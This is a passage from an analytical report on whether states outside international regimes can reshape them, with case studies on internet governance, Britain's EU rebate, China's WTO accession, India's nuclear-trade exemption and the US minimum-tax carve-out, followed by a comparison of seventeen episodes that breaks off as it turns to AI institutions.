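The outsiders deserve some credit for ending the special American role, which they had opposed for more than a decade. Their complaints had made the contract a diplomatic burden even before Snowden's leaks, and the Dubai vote had shown how many governments wanted a larger role for the ITU. But the American plan to withdraw was older than the summits, and ICANN also wanted the contract to end. "Like all organizations, ICANN wants to achieve autonomy," the internet scholar Milton Mueller wrote in comments published in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent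 to Transition DNS Functions* (2014). The United States also ruled out the intergovernmental control that China and Russia had wanted instead.

Most likely, outside pressure and the surveillance scandal determined when the United States gave up its role, while the United States and the technical bodies chose what replaced it. The outsiders therefore contributed to a real change in the rules but did not redesign the regime. The United States also gave up fairly little, since the task it surrendered was mostly clerical and ICANN remained a Californian company subject to American law.

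### The twenty-year review and the Doha conference

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reviewed the results of the two summits. Developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries were making decisions that affected them. Global Partners Digital (2025), a campaign group, describes a late dispute over whether to give governments their own segment of the Internet Governance Forum. The European Union and others wanted to protect the Forum's mixed membership. The compromise was a dialogue among governments that everyone else could join.

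The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the Forum a permanent part of the United Nations and affirmed that internet governance must remain multistakeholder. It also repeated the 2005 call for "enhanced cooperation", which governments had still not agreed how to carry out. India thought the text was not ambitious enough, but no state asked for a vote, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*. China had asked sixteen years earlier for intergovernmental talks to replace the Forum, which still could not give orders to ICANN in 2025. The next full review is due in 2035.

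The dispute moved back to the ITU in 2026. In March, its expert group on the Dubai treaty reported that members could not agree on what to do about having two versions in force. A regional organization of mostly post-Soviet states called for a new treaty conference and argued that countries with no interest in the regulations should not stop others from improving them. Other members proposed suspending the discussion. In November, African countries submitted their own amendment on how the ITU should review the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

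The ITU's top decision-making conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Delegates re-elected the organization's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the final documents. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that the closing announcement did not explain how members had settled the proposals on the internet and the Dubai treaty, and that only authorized ITU users could read the provisional texts.

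## Do economic and nuclear clubs change their rules for latecomers?

Anyone could connect to the internet without joining the bodies that ran it, but economic and nuclear clubs can keep their benefits, such as sales in a large market or supplies of nuclear fuel, from outsiders. An applicant may therefore accept poor terms to get in. But sometimes the members want something from the outsider. Britain and China joined economic clubs on terms that suited the existing members and gained influence later. India obtained an exemption without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the United States obtained one without adopting the global minimum tax.

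### Britain and the Community budget

Six countries began drafting the rules of the European Economic Community in 1955. Britain sent a trade official, Russell Bretherton, but withdrew him that November because it wanted a looser free-trade area. It founded one with six smaller countries in 1960 and applied to join the Community a year later.

The budget rules caused the most trouble. In April 1970, two months before entry talks with Britain opened, the six agreed to finance the Community from customs duties, levies on imported food and later a share of value added tax (VAT). Britain would pay a lot because it still bought much of its food from the Commonwealth, as CVCE's *The British contribution* explains. Almost 70 per cent of the budget went on the common farm policy, according to The Conversation's *The UK’s EU rebate explained*, but Britain's farms were structured differently and gained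 little from it. The entry treaty only delayed the problem, by letting Britain's share of the budget rise in steps from 8.6 per cent in 1973 to 18.9 per cent in 1977.

A new Labour government demanded a renegotiation in 1974. Britain and Ireland obtained a regional development fund, and in March 1975 the members agreed on refunds for countries in economic difficulty. British voters chose to stay in the Community that June. The refund scheme took effect in 1976, but Britain gained nothing from it because North Sea oil had improved its economy.

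Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, gives the following sums in millions of pounds.

| Year | Britain paid | Britain received, without refunds | Refunds | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 181 | 79 | – | 102 |
| 1975 | 342 | 398 | – | −56 |
| 1977 | 737 | 368 | – | 369 |
| 1979 | 1,606 | 659 | – | 947 |
| 1980 | 1,767 | 963 | 98 | 706 |
| 1981 | 2,174 | 1,084 | 693 | 397 |
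| 1982 | 2,863 | 1,238 | 1,019 | 606 |
| 1983 | 2,976 | 1,522 | 807 | 647 |

Britain was a net recipient from the European Community budget in 1975, the year of its referendum on membership. But over its first seven years as a member, it paid in about £2.4 billion more than it received, two-fifths of it in 1979. Margaret Thatcher became prime minister that year and asked the other Community leaders for £1 billion back. They offered £350 million, according to Elsom's *Britain's former rebate explained*. In May 1980 ministers agreed to cut Britain's net contribution by two-thirds for two years. The refunds Britain received from 1980 to 1983 covered slightly more than half of what it would otherwise have paid.

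These deals were temporary. Britain first tried to force a better one in May 1982 by holding up the annual decision on farm prices, but the other members outvoted it. By 1984 it was in a stronger position, because farm spending had nearly exhausted the Community's revenue and the members could raise the limit on VAT payments only if all ten agreed. Macau Daily Times' *This day in history* reports that Thatcher asked for £730 million a year at a summit that March and refused £580 million. She also considered withholding Britain's payments. In June, at Fontainebleau, the leaders agreed to raise the VAT limit and gave Britain a lasting rebate.

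Hansard (1984) also records that Britain would get a rebate of 1 billion ecu, the Community's accounting currency, for 1984. After that, it would get 66 per cent of the gap between its share of VAT payments and its share of Community spending. For example, if Britain supplied 20 per cent of the VAT and received 12 per cent of a 25 billion ecu budget, the gap would be 8 per cent of the budget, or 2 billion ecu, and the rebate would be 1.32 billion.

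According to Hansard (1986), the payment for 1984 was £605 million, only slightly more than the amount Thatcher had refused in March. The formula was worth far more. Hansard's *EU Budget* (1997) puts the rebate at £1.3 billion in the financial year 1985–86 and £2.4 billion in 1996–97, and its yearly figures total £24.7 billion over twelve years.

Britain won a lasting change eleven and a half years after joining, which contradicts the lesson Smith drew from its late entry. But the change was an exemption that left the farm policy in place, and the formula ignored the customs duties and food levies that Britain had first complained about. The other members paid for the rebate, and some of them then wanted exemptions too. By 2014 Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden paid only a quarter of their normal share of its cost, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *UK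 national contribution and rebate* (2014).

The weak claim fits this case well. If Britain had been a founder, it could have objected to the budget rules before paying anything under them. It might not have won, because France wanted generous farm support as part of the original bargain.

### China's entry to the World Trade Organization

China helped found GATT, the WTO's predecessor, but was not a founding member of the WTO. In 1948 the Republic of China was one of GATT's 23 original parties. In 1950 the Nationalist government, which had lost the civil war and moved to Taiwan, withdrew. The Communist government in Beijing never accepted this withdrawal as valid. In 1986 it asked to resume China's old place, but the members made it negotiate as a newcomer. It took part in the talks that created the WTO, but it had not settled its own terms when the organization opened in 1995. China joined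 on 11 December 2001.

Davis finds that allies of the existing members tend to enter organizations faster and on easier terms, while rivals face more conditions. The WTO's procedure allows such unequal treatment. Kennard (2017) explains in *The Politics of Expertise* that an applicant may have to give up rights that other members have or accept duties that no WTO agreement contains. China had to do both under its entry protocol.

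| Matter | Usual rule for members | China's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duties, which a country may charge on goods sold abroad too cheaply | Compare the export price with the price in the exporter's home market | For 15 years, importing countries could use prices or costs from another country instead |
| Surges of imports | A country may restrict imports from all members if they seriously injure its industry | For 12 years, countries could restrict Chinese goods alone, and had less to prove |
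| Taxes on exports | Generally allowed | Banned except on 84 listed products, with no end date |

The anti-dumping clause could create a duty where there would otherwise be none. If a Chinese firm charged $100 for a product both at home and abroad, the usual comparison would show no dumping. But if the importing country compared the export price with a $140 price from a third country, it would find that the firm was selling $40 too cheaply.

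Other WTO members used China's entry terms against it. In 2009 the United States put a 35 per cent tariff on Chinese tyres under the clause on import surges. In 2012 WTO appeal judges ruled that China could not use the general exception for conservation to defend its export taxes on raw materials, because its entry terms did not provide for that exception. China lost a similar case about its export taxes on rare earths in 2014 and dropped them the next year.

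The special rule on import surges ended in 2013, but its end date was part of the original deal, so its expiry is not evidence of China's later influence. China argued that the anti-dumping clause had expired in December 2016 and brought a case against the European Union, which was still using other countries' prices. China suspended the case in 2019, and it then lapsed. The EU had meanwhile adopted a new method that it could apply to any country where the state seriously distorted prices.

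China gained influence in negotiations. Its share of world goods exports rose from about 4 per cent in 2001 to about 15 per cent in 2021. By July 2008 it was one of the seven parties that tried to settle the main issues in the Doha trade round. The talks broke down when the United States could not agree with India and China on how far developing countries could protect their farmers.

New WTO agreements normally need consensus. In 2020 the United States, the European Union and Japan proposed stricter limits on industrial subsidies, aimed largely at China, but they could not add them to the WTO's rules without Chinese consent. China has not rewritten the founding agreements in its own favour either. India has also contributed to the deadlock by blocking several proposals, as has the United States, which stopped the appeals system from working in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges.

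China joined on the founders' terms and has since used its position mainly to block further changes it dislikes. Davis notes that many people now ask whether admitting China was a mistake. Members could not easily correct it, since international organizations rarely expel anyone.

### India's nuclear exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded because India, which had obtained technology from abroad for peaceful purposes, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it makes decisions by consensus, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

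In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to countries not recognized as nuclear-armed only if they opened all their nuclear activities to the IAEA. This excluded India, which was developing weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could not qualify by joining the treaty as a nuclear-armed state, because the treaty gives that status only to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

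The United States sponsored the exception for India. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to work towards civil nuclear trade, which required the other suppliers' consent. *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs, 2016) points out that some governments also wanted closer ties with India for strategic reasons unrelated to nuclear trade.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed an American draft exemption for India in August 2008 and proposed more than 50 amendments. Several wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon. India demanded a "clean" exemption, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. At a second meeting in September, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reports that Secretary of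 State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls in two days. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao of China, whose delegation then missed the last day, according to Pacific Forum (2019). On 6 September the 45 members adopted the exemption by consensus. The Carnegie Endowment counted only a dozen changes to the draft and called them superficial.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's side of the bargain:

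- It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection.
- It would follow the group's export guidelines and not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.
- It would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

In return, members could sell to the inspected civilian facilities. A new nuclear test would not automatically end this trade, although New Zealand declared it would expect the exemption to become void. Members would consult, but any supplier that wanted to keep trading could block a joint decision to stop.

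India got most of the change it had asked for, so this is a clear exemption for an outsider. It depended on a founder willing to spend three years and much diplomatic effort on India's behalf. The suppliers also had their own reasons, since French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors and the group needed more exporters to follow its guidelines. Hibbs cites one member's estimate that 110 countries could supply goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, more than half of them outside the group.

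### Why India is still not a member

The exemption gave India no vote. The group's chair was to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India could not block them. In June 2011 the members agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to parties to the NPT. India objected that this weakened the exemption it had won three years earlier.

The United States announced its support for Indian membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2010, and India applied in May 2016. Any member can block an applicant, and China, which joined only in 2004, insists that the group first agree on a general policy for states outside the NPT, according to Dawn's *China against India-specific NSG waiver*. Such a policy would also open a path to membership for China's close partner Pakistan, which has applied too.

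In June 2016 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a diplomatic source who said that Russia, Brazil, Austria, New Zealand, Ireland and Turkey, as well as China, had opposed India's application. Some of these governments objected to admitting any state that had not signed the NPT. In early 2026 EurAsian Times' *China’s “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle* described Beijing as the main remaining barrier. India was still seeking support that June, when Slovakia backed its bid, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

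China gave way on the exemption in 2008 but not on membership. Its greater power by 2016 and its worsening relations with India probably explain part of the difference. Membership would also let India block Pakistan's entry, which the exemption did not. Hibbs raised this possibility four months before the members first considered India's application. A later draft of entry terms would have required a new member from outside the NPT to promise not to block another such applicant, according to Scroll.in's *NSG’s draft proposal on accepting non-NPT states as members*. The members did not adopt it.

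### The American exception to the minimum tax

The global minimum tax is meant to stop large companies from moving profits to countries with very low taxes. More than 140 countries negotiated it in the Inclusive Framework, a forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They agreed on a rate of 15 per cent in 2021, with strong support from the Biden administration. The United States approved the plan in principle but never passed laws to adopt it, as Fenwick's *What OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for U.S. Multinationals* explains.

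The rules allow other countries to collect tax that a company's home country does not. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country where it pays 9 per cent. It owes $6 million more to reach the minimum, leaving aside deductions. Three rules determine who can collect it:

1. The country where the company earned the profit can collect the $6 million through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
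3. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The United States had its own minimum taxes, but these did not meet the standard for the income inclusion rule. Other countries could therefore tax the low-taxed profits of American companies, even those earned in the United States.

In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare countermeasures. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a retaliatory tax, Section 899. It would have raised taxes on the American income of companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair, including the undertaxed profits rule. The rate would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points. In late June the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed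 to exclude American companies from parts of the minimum tax. Congress then dropped Section 899 at the Treasury's request.

The G7 could not change the rules for everyone else. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that all 147 members of the Inclusive Framework had agreed to put the exclusion into effect, as RSM (2026) reports. The main terms are as follows:

| Matter | Treatment of groups with an American parent company |
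|---|---|
| Income inclusion rule | They can choose to be exempt |
| Undertaxed profits rule | They can choose to be exempt |
| Domestic top-up taxes | They must still pay |
| Start | Financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026 |
| Legal effect | Each country with the minimum tax has to put the exemption into its own rules |

EY (2026) describes this as an exemption from most of the minimum tax. In the example, the low-tax country can still collect the $6 million, but if it does not, no other country can under these rules. The stated reason was that American law already taxed domestic and foreign profits well enough (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). The members wrote the exemption for any country with a suitable tax system, but only the United States qualified when they adopted it, much as only the United States fitted the description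 of the reserved seat in the seabed agreement.

The sequence is strong evidence of American influence, since the other governments conceded soon after a specific threat and the United States withdrew the threat in return. Critics say the deal favours powerful companies and may shift tax negotiations towards the United Nations (RegFollower, 2026). Republican leaders on tax policy praised the deal, but Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation* (2026) suggests they may press countries that are slow to carry it out.

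The United States was only partly absent, because it had helped write the rules and still belonged to the forum that could change them. A country outside the forum could have made the same threat, but the threat would have had little effect unless that country's market was comparably large.

### Who needed whom?

In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the four powers differed in how well they could do outside the clubs and in how much the members would gain from accommodating them.

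| Power and date | What it wanted | What the members wanted from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1973 | Access to the Community's market | A larger Community, but the six could manage without Britain | Joined under existing rules, with a transition |
| China, 2001 | Secure access for its exports | Access to its growing market and limits on its exports | Joined on stricter terms than other members |
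| India, 2008 | Uranium and reactors without giving up its weapons | Sales, a strategic partner and compliance with export rules | Exemption, without membership |
| United States, 2025–26 | Freedom from foreign top-up taxes | An end to the threat of retaliation | Exemption from two of the three main rules |

China's case shows that economic size alone does not guarantee good terms. The members wanted access to China's market, but China also needed access to theirs, and before it joined, the US Congress could reconsider the normal tariff rates on Chinese goods every year. Some Chinese leaders also welcomed strict conditions because these helped them push through reforms at home. They may therefore have accepted terms that a government with other aims would have refused.

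India and the United States did not need to join these clubs, because India could continue its nuclear programme with less foreign fuel and American companies could operate under American tax law. The members had to exempt them or accept the consequences of leaving them dissatisfied. Germany was in a similar position in 1926, when other governments needed it in the League of Nations and gave it a permanent Council seat.

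### What a veto adds

A concession won before entry covers the problems that negotiators foresee, while a member's veto also applies to questions that arise later and can be used repeatedly or traded for something else. Britain's transition period in the Community expired after a few years, but membership let it reopen the budget question in 1980 and again in 1984. China accepted harsh terms to enter the WTO, but since then the members have been unable to reach consensus without it. India obtained generous terms from the Nuclear Suppliers Group but could not stop the members from later narrowing them.

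A latecomer's veto is most useful when the other members need a decision. Britain could demand a lasting rebate in 1984 because the Community was running out of money and could not raise the VAT limit without British consent. Britain's objection to farm prices in 1982 achieved nothing because the others could set them by majority. A veto also cannot make members change rules they are content with. China can block new WTO subsidy rules, but its veto could not remove the ban on its export taxes.

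The same voting rules can partly protect exemptions. The nuclear suppliers would need consensus to withdraw India's exemption, so it is safe as long as one member supports it. The American tax exemption is less secure because each country applies it through its own law and could change that law. The threat of retaliation protects this exemption better than the forum's procedures do.

Existing members are more cautious about admitting a power than about exempting it from the rules, because admission gives it a veto. They can ask it to promise in advance how it will use that veto, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's draft on India and Pakistan did, but the group has no court that could enforce the promise.

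## What separates the cases where outsiders changed the rules from those where they did not?

Most of the cases so far are famous, but researchers have also collected data on hundreds of ordinary disputes between states and international organizations. These data mostly concern states that left an organization, so they are only indirect evidence about powers that never joined.

### What states gain by leaving

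*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) provides the fullest count of exits. It covers formal organizations, meaning those with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Using news archives and other records, it counts 488 exits since 1914. Of these, 387 were withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year, and the rest were suspensions. Withdrawals have not become more common. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful of them were formal organizations by this definition.

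States carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw, but some of the other threats succeed without an exit. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, and stayed after it won lower costs for itself. In other cases, governments may have bluffed or lost interest. The rate depends on what counts as a threat. In regional organizations alone, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945. They found that exits and threats often led members to strengthen an organization, but that the result also depended on outside events and on the members' power and preferences.

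Organizations sometimes reform after a state withdraws, but exit alone rarely causes deep change, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. One reason may be that members willing to concede tend to do so while the state is only threatening to leave, so the states that do leave are those whose demands the members found hardest to accept. About half of the states that withdraw later return, but an exit can also produce reform without a return. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, which lost a quarter of its budget and cut its staff. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, but the United States did not come back.

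Repeated exits bring less leverage as other members prepare for the next one. The United States used to pay more than 20 per cent of UNESCO's budget, but only about 8 per cent after it rejoined under President Biden, according to LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test* (2025). Returns may also become less common. Cottiero's *Five Questions on America’s Withdrawal from International Organizations* (2026) argues that earlier American exits were mostly tactical, whereas the current ones reflect hostility to international organizations and come with cuts to the diplomatic staff who would manage a return.

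### Do organizations survive the loss of a powerful member?

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organization counted as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, unless another organization took over its work. The study used a survival model, which estimates how an event changes the risk of death in the following year, and controlled for each organization's region, purpose, size and openness to new members, and for the world wars.

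Withdrawals in general had no clear effect on an organization's risk of death, but when a founding member left, the risk for the next year was about five times as high (a coefficient of 1.66). The estimate is imprecise, and the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20. Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing, as when states abandoned the Warsaw Pact at the end of the Cold War.

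Organizations that lost an economically powerful member tended to survive longer. Only five of the 51 that lost such a member died, and none of the 12 that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 did. These results depend somewhat on the method used. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the risk of death rose when a larger share of members left, but this effect disappeared in the published version.

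An organization can also survive while doing much less. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) therefore applies a stricter test to 115 cases in which the United States withdrew support from an international institution between 1945 and 2020. An institution passed if its membership, its members' commitment and its regular activity all held up in the ten years after the withdrawal, compared with the ten years before. About two-thirds passed, including 80 per cent of organizations but only 55 per cent of agreements, which have fewer staff and procedures to keep them going.

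Institutions did better if other powerful states belonged to them, if they had strong rules and staff of their own, or if they dealt with human rights. They did worse if the United States was essential to the problem or actively undermined them, which lowered the chance of passing by about 29 percentage points. Heinkelmann-Wild judged how essential the United States was in each case from news coverage and research, some of it presumably written after the outcome was known, so the effect may look larger than it was.

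An institution can survive because its members gave way to the United States, so its survival does not prove that the United States had no influence. In *The West Must Act Decisively* (2026), Heinkelmann-Wild writes that during Trump's first term, other Western states helped institutions survive partly by accommodating American demands.

### Why leaving differs from never joining

A state that leaves takes away money, staff and cooperation that the other members rely on, while one that never joined can only offer things they have learned to do without. Most organizations also require six months to a year of notice, which gives both sides a deadline while the departing state is still a member.

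States that leave a regime also face consequences that states that never joined do not. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that states that exit are more likely to have their political risk ratings downgraded and less likely to win elected seats on the UN Security Council, and that other countries sign fewer treaties with them. A state that never joined has broken no promise, so it can stay out for decades with few consequences, but for the same reason its absence puts less pressure on the members.

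The exit data also miss many of the agreements in the earlier cases because, as Good Authority explains, they exclude treaties without a headquarters and agreements such as the Paris climate accord. Heinkelmann-Wild's data fit those cases better, because they count a treaty that the United States signed but never ratified as a withdrawal. Both datasets suggest that losing a major power seldom destroys an institution, but neither measures how often the members rewrite their rules to suit that power.

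### Building somewhere else

An outsider may also put its effort into new institutions. In *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, Stephen and Scherzinger (2026) identified 93 international bodies that China helped to found between 1990 and 2024. China was the main sponsor of 16, one of several leaders in 27, and only a founding member in the other 50. It founded 22 of the 93 with the United States, none of them after 2012.

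Many of these bodies, such as the International Bamboo and Rattan Organization, have no competitors. The bodies China led are mostly regional. The clearest exception is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which is also the only treaty-based organization in the data that gives China special voting rights. The study excludes reforms within existing organizations, so it cannot show whether China builds new bodies more often than it works through old ones. China does both, since it remains heavily involved in the World Bank and the IMF.

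Russia, an outsider to the Budapest Convention, took the subject of cybercrime to another forum. It had long opposed the convention, a Council of Europe treaty, and in 2017 it began to promote a UN treaty instead. Cottiero describes how Russia won a negotiating committee in 2019 and how the General Assembly adopted a treaty without a vote in December 2024. This gave Russia a rival to the Budapest Convention but did not change the convention itself. The new treaty's text differs substantially from Russia's proposal and contains human rights safeguards that other states demanded.

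### Seventeen episodes compared

The table covers seventeen episodes from twelve regimes. "Need" is what the members stood to gain if the power took part or stopped obstructing them. Reopening the rules counts as easy if members could use a decision, an interpretation or a side agreement before much depended on the old rule, and as moderate if they had to amend a treaty or national laws. It counts as hard if nearly everyone had to agree, if users had invested heavily in the existing rules, or if the change would give the newcomer a permanent veto. The years run from the power's first clear demand to the change.

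| Outsider and regime | Kind of absence | Need | Outside option | Reopening | Members | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, League of Nations | Helped draft, never joined | High | Good | Expensive | Split | – | Weakened, later replaced |
| Germany, League sanctions | Excluded, then joined | High | Fair | Cheap | United | 1 | Near-exemption |
| United States, Permanent Court | Never joined | Some | Good | Moderate | United | 3, to an offer | Concessions never took effect |
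| United States, seabed mining | Helped draft, never joined | High | Good | Cheap | United | 12 | Rules rewritten |
| United States, peacekeepers and the Criminal Court | Helped draft, never joined | High | Good | Cheap | United at first | Under 1 | Temporary exemption |
| United States, crime of aggression | Helped draft, never joined | Some | Fair | Cheap | Split | 12 | Exemption |
| United States, amending the Court's Statute | Helped draft, never joined | Some | Fair | Expensive | United | – | Refused, Court weakened |
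| China and India, ozone | Stayed out | High | Fair, worsening | Moderate | United | 1 | Rules rewritten |
| United States, Kyoto | Helped draft, never joined | High | Good | Expensive | Split | – | Weakened, later succeeded by Paris |
| China and others, internet names | Little part in founding | Low | Poor | Expensive | Split | 13 | American contract ended, but governments did not take over |
| China, internet protocols | Little part in founding | Low | Poor | Expensive | United | – | No effect |
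| Britain, Community budget | Declined, then excluded | Low at entry | Poor | Expensive | United | 10, as a member | Joined on founders' terms, later exempted |
| China, WTO | Kept out until it met terms | Some | Poor | Expensive | United | – | Joined on stricter terms |
| India, nuclear trade | Excluded | Some | Fair | Cheap | Split | 3 | Exemption |
| India, nuclear suppliers' membership | Excluded | Low | Good | Expensive | Split | – | No effect so far |
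| United States, minimum tax | Helped draft, never adopted | High | Good | Moderate | United | 1 | Exemption |
| Russia, cybercrime | Never joined | Low | Fair | Expensive | United | 7 | Rival treaty |

This comparison leaves out two earlier cases because the Soviet Union did not demand a change to the League's rules when it joined, and the United States was a member of the International Maritime Organization throughout its talks on a carbon price for ships.

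In seven cases, members agreed to a new rule or an exemption for a power still outside the regime, and the change took effect. These were Germany's reading of the sanctions rule, the seabed agreement, the peacekeeper exemption, the aggression exclusion, the ozone fund, India's nuclear trade and the American tax exemption.

| Condition | Share of episodes in which the outsider obtained the change |
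|---|---|
| Need for the power | High: 5 of 7. Some: 2 of 5. Low: 0 of 5 |
| Outside option | Good: 3 of 7. Fair: 4 of 6. Poor: 0 of 4 |
| Reopening the rules | Cheap: 5 of 5. Moderate: 2 of 3. Expensive: 0 of 9 |
| Members | United: 5 of 11. Split: 2 of 6 |

The cases are best separated by how much the members needed the outside power and how hard it was to reopen the rules. In all five cases where the need was high and reopening was easy or moderately hard, the outsider got the change it wanted. Members of the League and Kyoto also badly needed the United States, but their rules were hard to reopen, and the United States got no such change.

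However, the pattern for reopening may look neater than it is, because anyone who rates these cases knows how they ended. If members accepted a change readily, a rater can easily conclude afterward that it required little sacrifice from them. A fairer test would use raters who had read only documents from before each decision.

An outsider apparently needs a tolerable alternative to joining, since no power with a poor one changed the rules from outside. But outsiders with a good alternative succeeded no more often than those with a fair one. Unity among members made little difference because members can unite to make concessions, as they did in the seabed treaty, or to refuse them, as they did in the Criminal Court. How a power came to be outside also explains little. Some powers that had helped to draft the rules succeeded and others failed, and the same was true of powers that the members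 had excluded.

Five of the seven successes took three years or less. The seabed and aggression changes each took twelve, but the outsider spent most of that time waiting for the members to reach a decision of their own. The seabed change came when the treaty was about to take effect, and the aggression change came after the Court's members had finally taken up the definition. This suggests that how long an outsider presses matters less than whether it is pressing when members have to decide something anyway.

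### Cases that fit badly

The Permanent Court's members were willing to make concessions and could reopen its rules with moderate effort. The changes still failed because the US Senate rejected them. The table has no column for whether a power's own institutions will accept a deal.

India's nuclear exemption does not fit well either, since the suppliers needed India only moderately and several resisted. American sponsorship won India the exemption but not membership in their group. A sponsor among the members may therefore make up for an outsider's limited leverage, but only if no other member is determined to veto.

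In the internet case, outsiders got part of what they wanted even though the regime hardly needed them and was hard to change, but the United States had planned to give up its contract anyway. It is also hard to attribute the aggression exclusion to the Court's need for outsiders, because several of its own members wanted narrow rules.

### Three rival explanations

An outsider's success seems to depend on how much the members need it for the particular problem, as well as on its power. Power clearly matters, since every outsider in the table is a large state and India relied on American help. But the United States was the outsider in eight episodes and obtained its change in only four. China won the ozone fund in 1990, when the members needed it more, but failed to replace the internet's protocols three decades later, when it was far more powerful. Heinkelmann-Wild's finding that institutions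 suffer most where the United States is essential to the problem supports this reading.

Power may also affect when states act. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states in relative decline are more likely to withdraw, and suggest these states press their demands before their position worsens.

Another possibility is that the members already wanted the same change as the outsider. This explains much of the seabed treaty's shift towards markets and the general design of the Paris Agreement. It does not explain the reserved seabed seat or the minimum tax exemption, which suited only the United States. Heinkelmann-Wild also tested whether institutions survived American withdrawal better when their members voted alike at the UN, and found no significant effect. But UN voting is a rough measure of agreement, and the test looked at whether institutions survived, not whether their rules changed.

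Outside shocks are the most serious rival explanation, because they can cause both a power's absence and a change in the rules. Withdrawals rose sharply in 1935–1940 and again in 1949–1952, when the approach of the Second World War and then the early Cold War were also upsetting international rules. In the table, shocks seem to matter most for regimes that were hard to reopen. The League gave way to the United Nations after a world war, and the American internet contract ended after a surveillance scandal. China's rapid growth undermined Kyoto's division between rich and poor countries. The quicker concessions on ozone, peacekeepers and nuclear trade needed no comparable upheaval. Outsiders' leverage therefore explains these easier changes better than it explains changes to regimes that were hard to reopen.

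### What the missing cases could change

Seventeen episodes are too few to show how these conditions work together. Three levels each of need, outside option and expense, and two of unity, make 54 possible combinations, so most never occur in the table. The episodes are also not independent. The United States is the outsider in eight, and several of those involve the same problem with the Senate. Governments also learned from earlier cases, as when the drafters of the Paris Agreement tried to avoid Kyoto's fate. The table can show that outsiders sometimes change rules, but not how often they would in new cases.

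The most important omission from these cases is the regimes that were never founded. *Dispensing with the indispensable nation?* (Fehl and Thimm 2019) lists the Kyoto Protocol, the International Criminal Court and the landmine treaty as agreements that went ahead without the United States. But governments dropped a proposed agreement to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States opposed it. Before going ahead, founders have to judge how much the United States matters to the problem, what a compromise would require and whether other states can lead. The regimes that exist are therefore disproportionately those whose founders thought they could manage without the absent power. Studying only those regimes understates what a power can achieve by staying out.

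Outsiders that never asked for changes create the opposite bias. The United States has not visibly campaigned to change dozens of treaties that await the Senate's consent. In some cases it may have had no strong objection to the rules, and in others it may have seen no chance of altering them. Only the latter cases are evidence of weakness, and a list of unratified treaties does not show which ones they are.

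Some invented numbers illustrate how much the omitted cases could matter. Outsiders obtained their change in seven of the seventeen episodes, or 41 per cent. Adding thirty quiet absences in which the power wanted a change and got none would lower that rate to 15 per cent. Adding instead ten projects that an absent power had stopped altogether would raise the rate of influence to 63 per cent, although stopping a regime is not the same as reshaping one. With both additions, the rate would be 30 per cent.

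## Which AI institutions now exist, and which powers are missing from them?

No single regime covers frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Governments have instead started several bodies since 2020, and the United States or China is missing from most of them. Some deal with the dangers of frontier models, while others mainly help countries obtain and use AI, or apply human rights principles to it.

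| Body | Started | Main purpose | United States | China |
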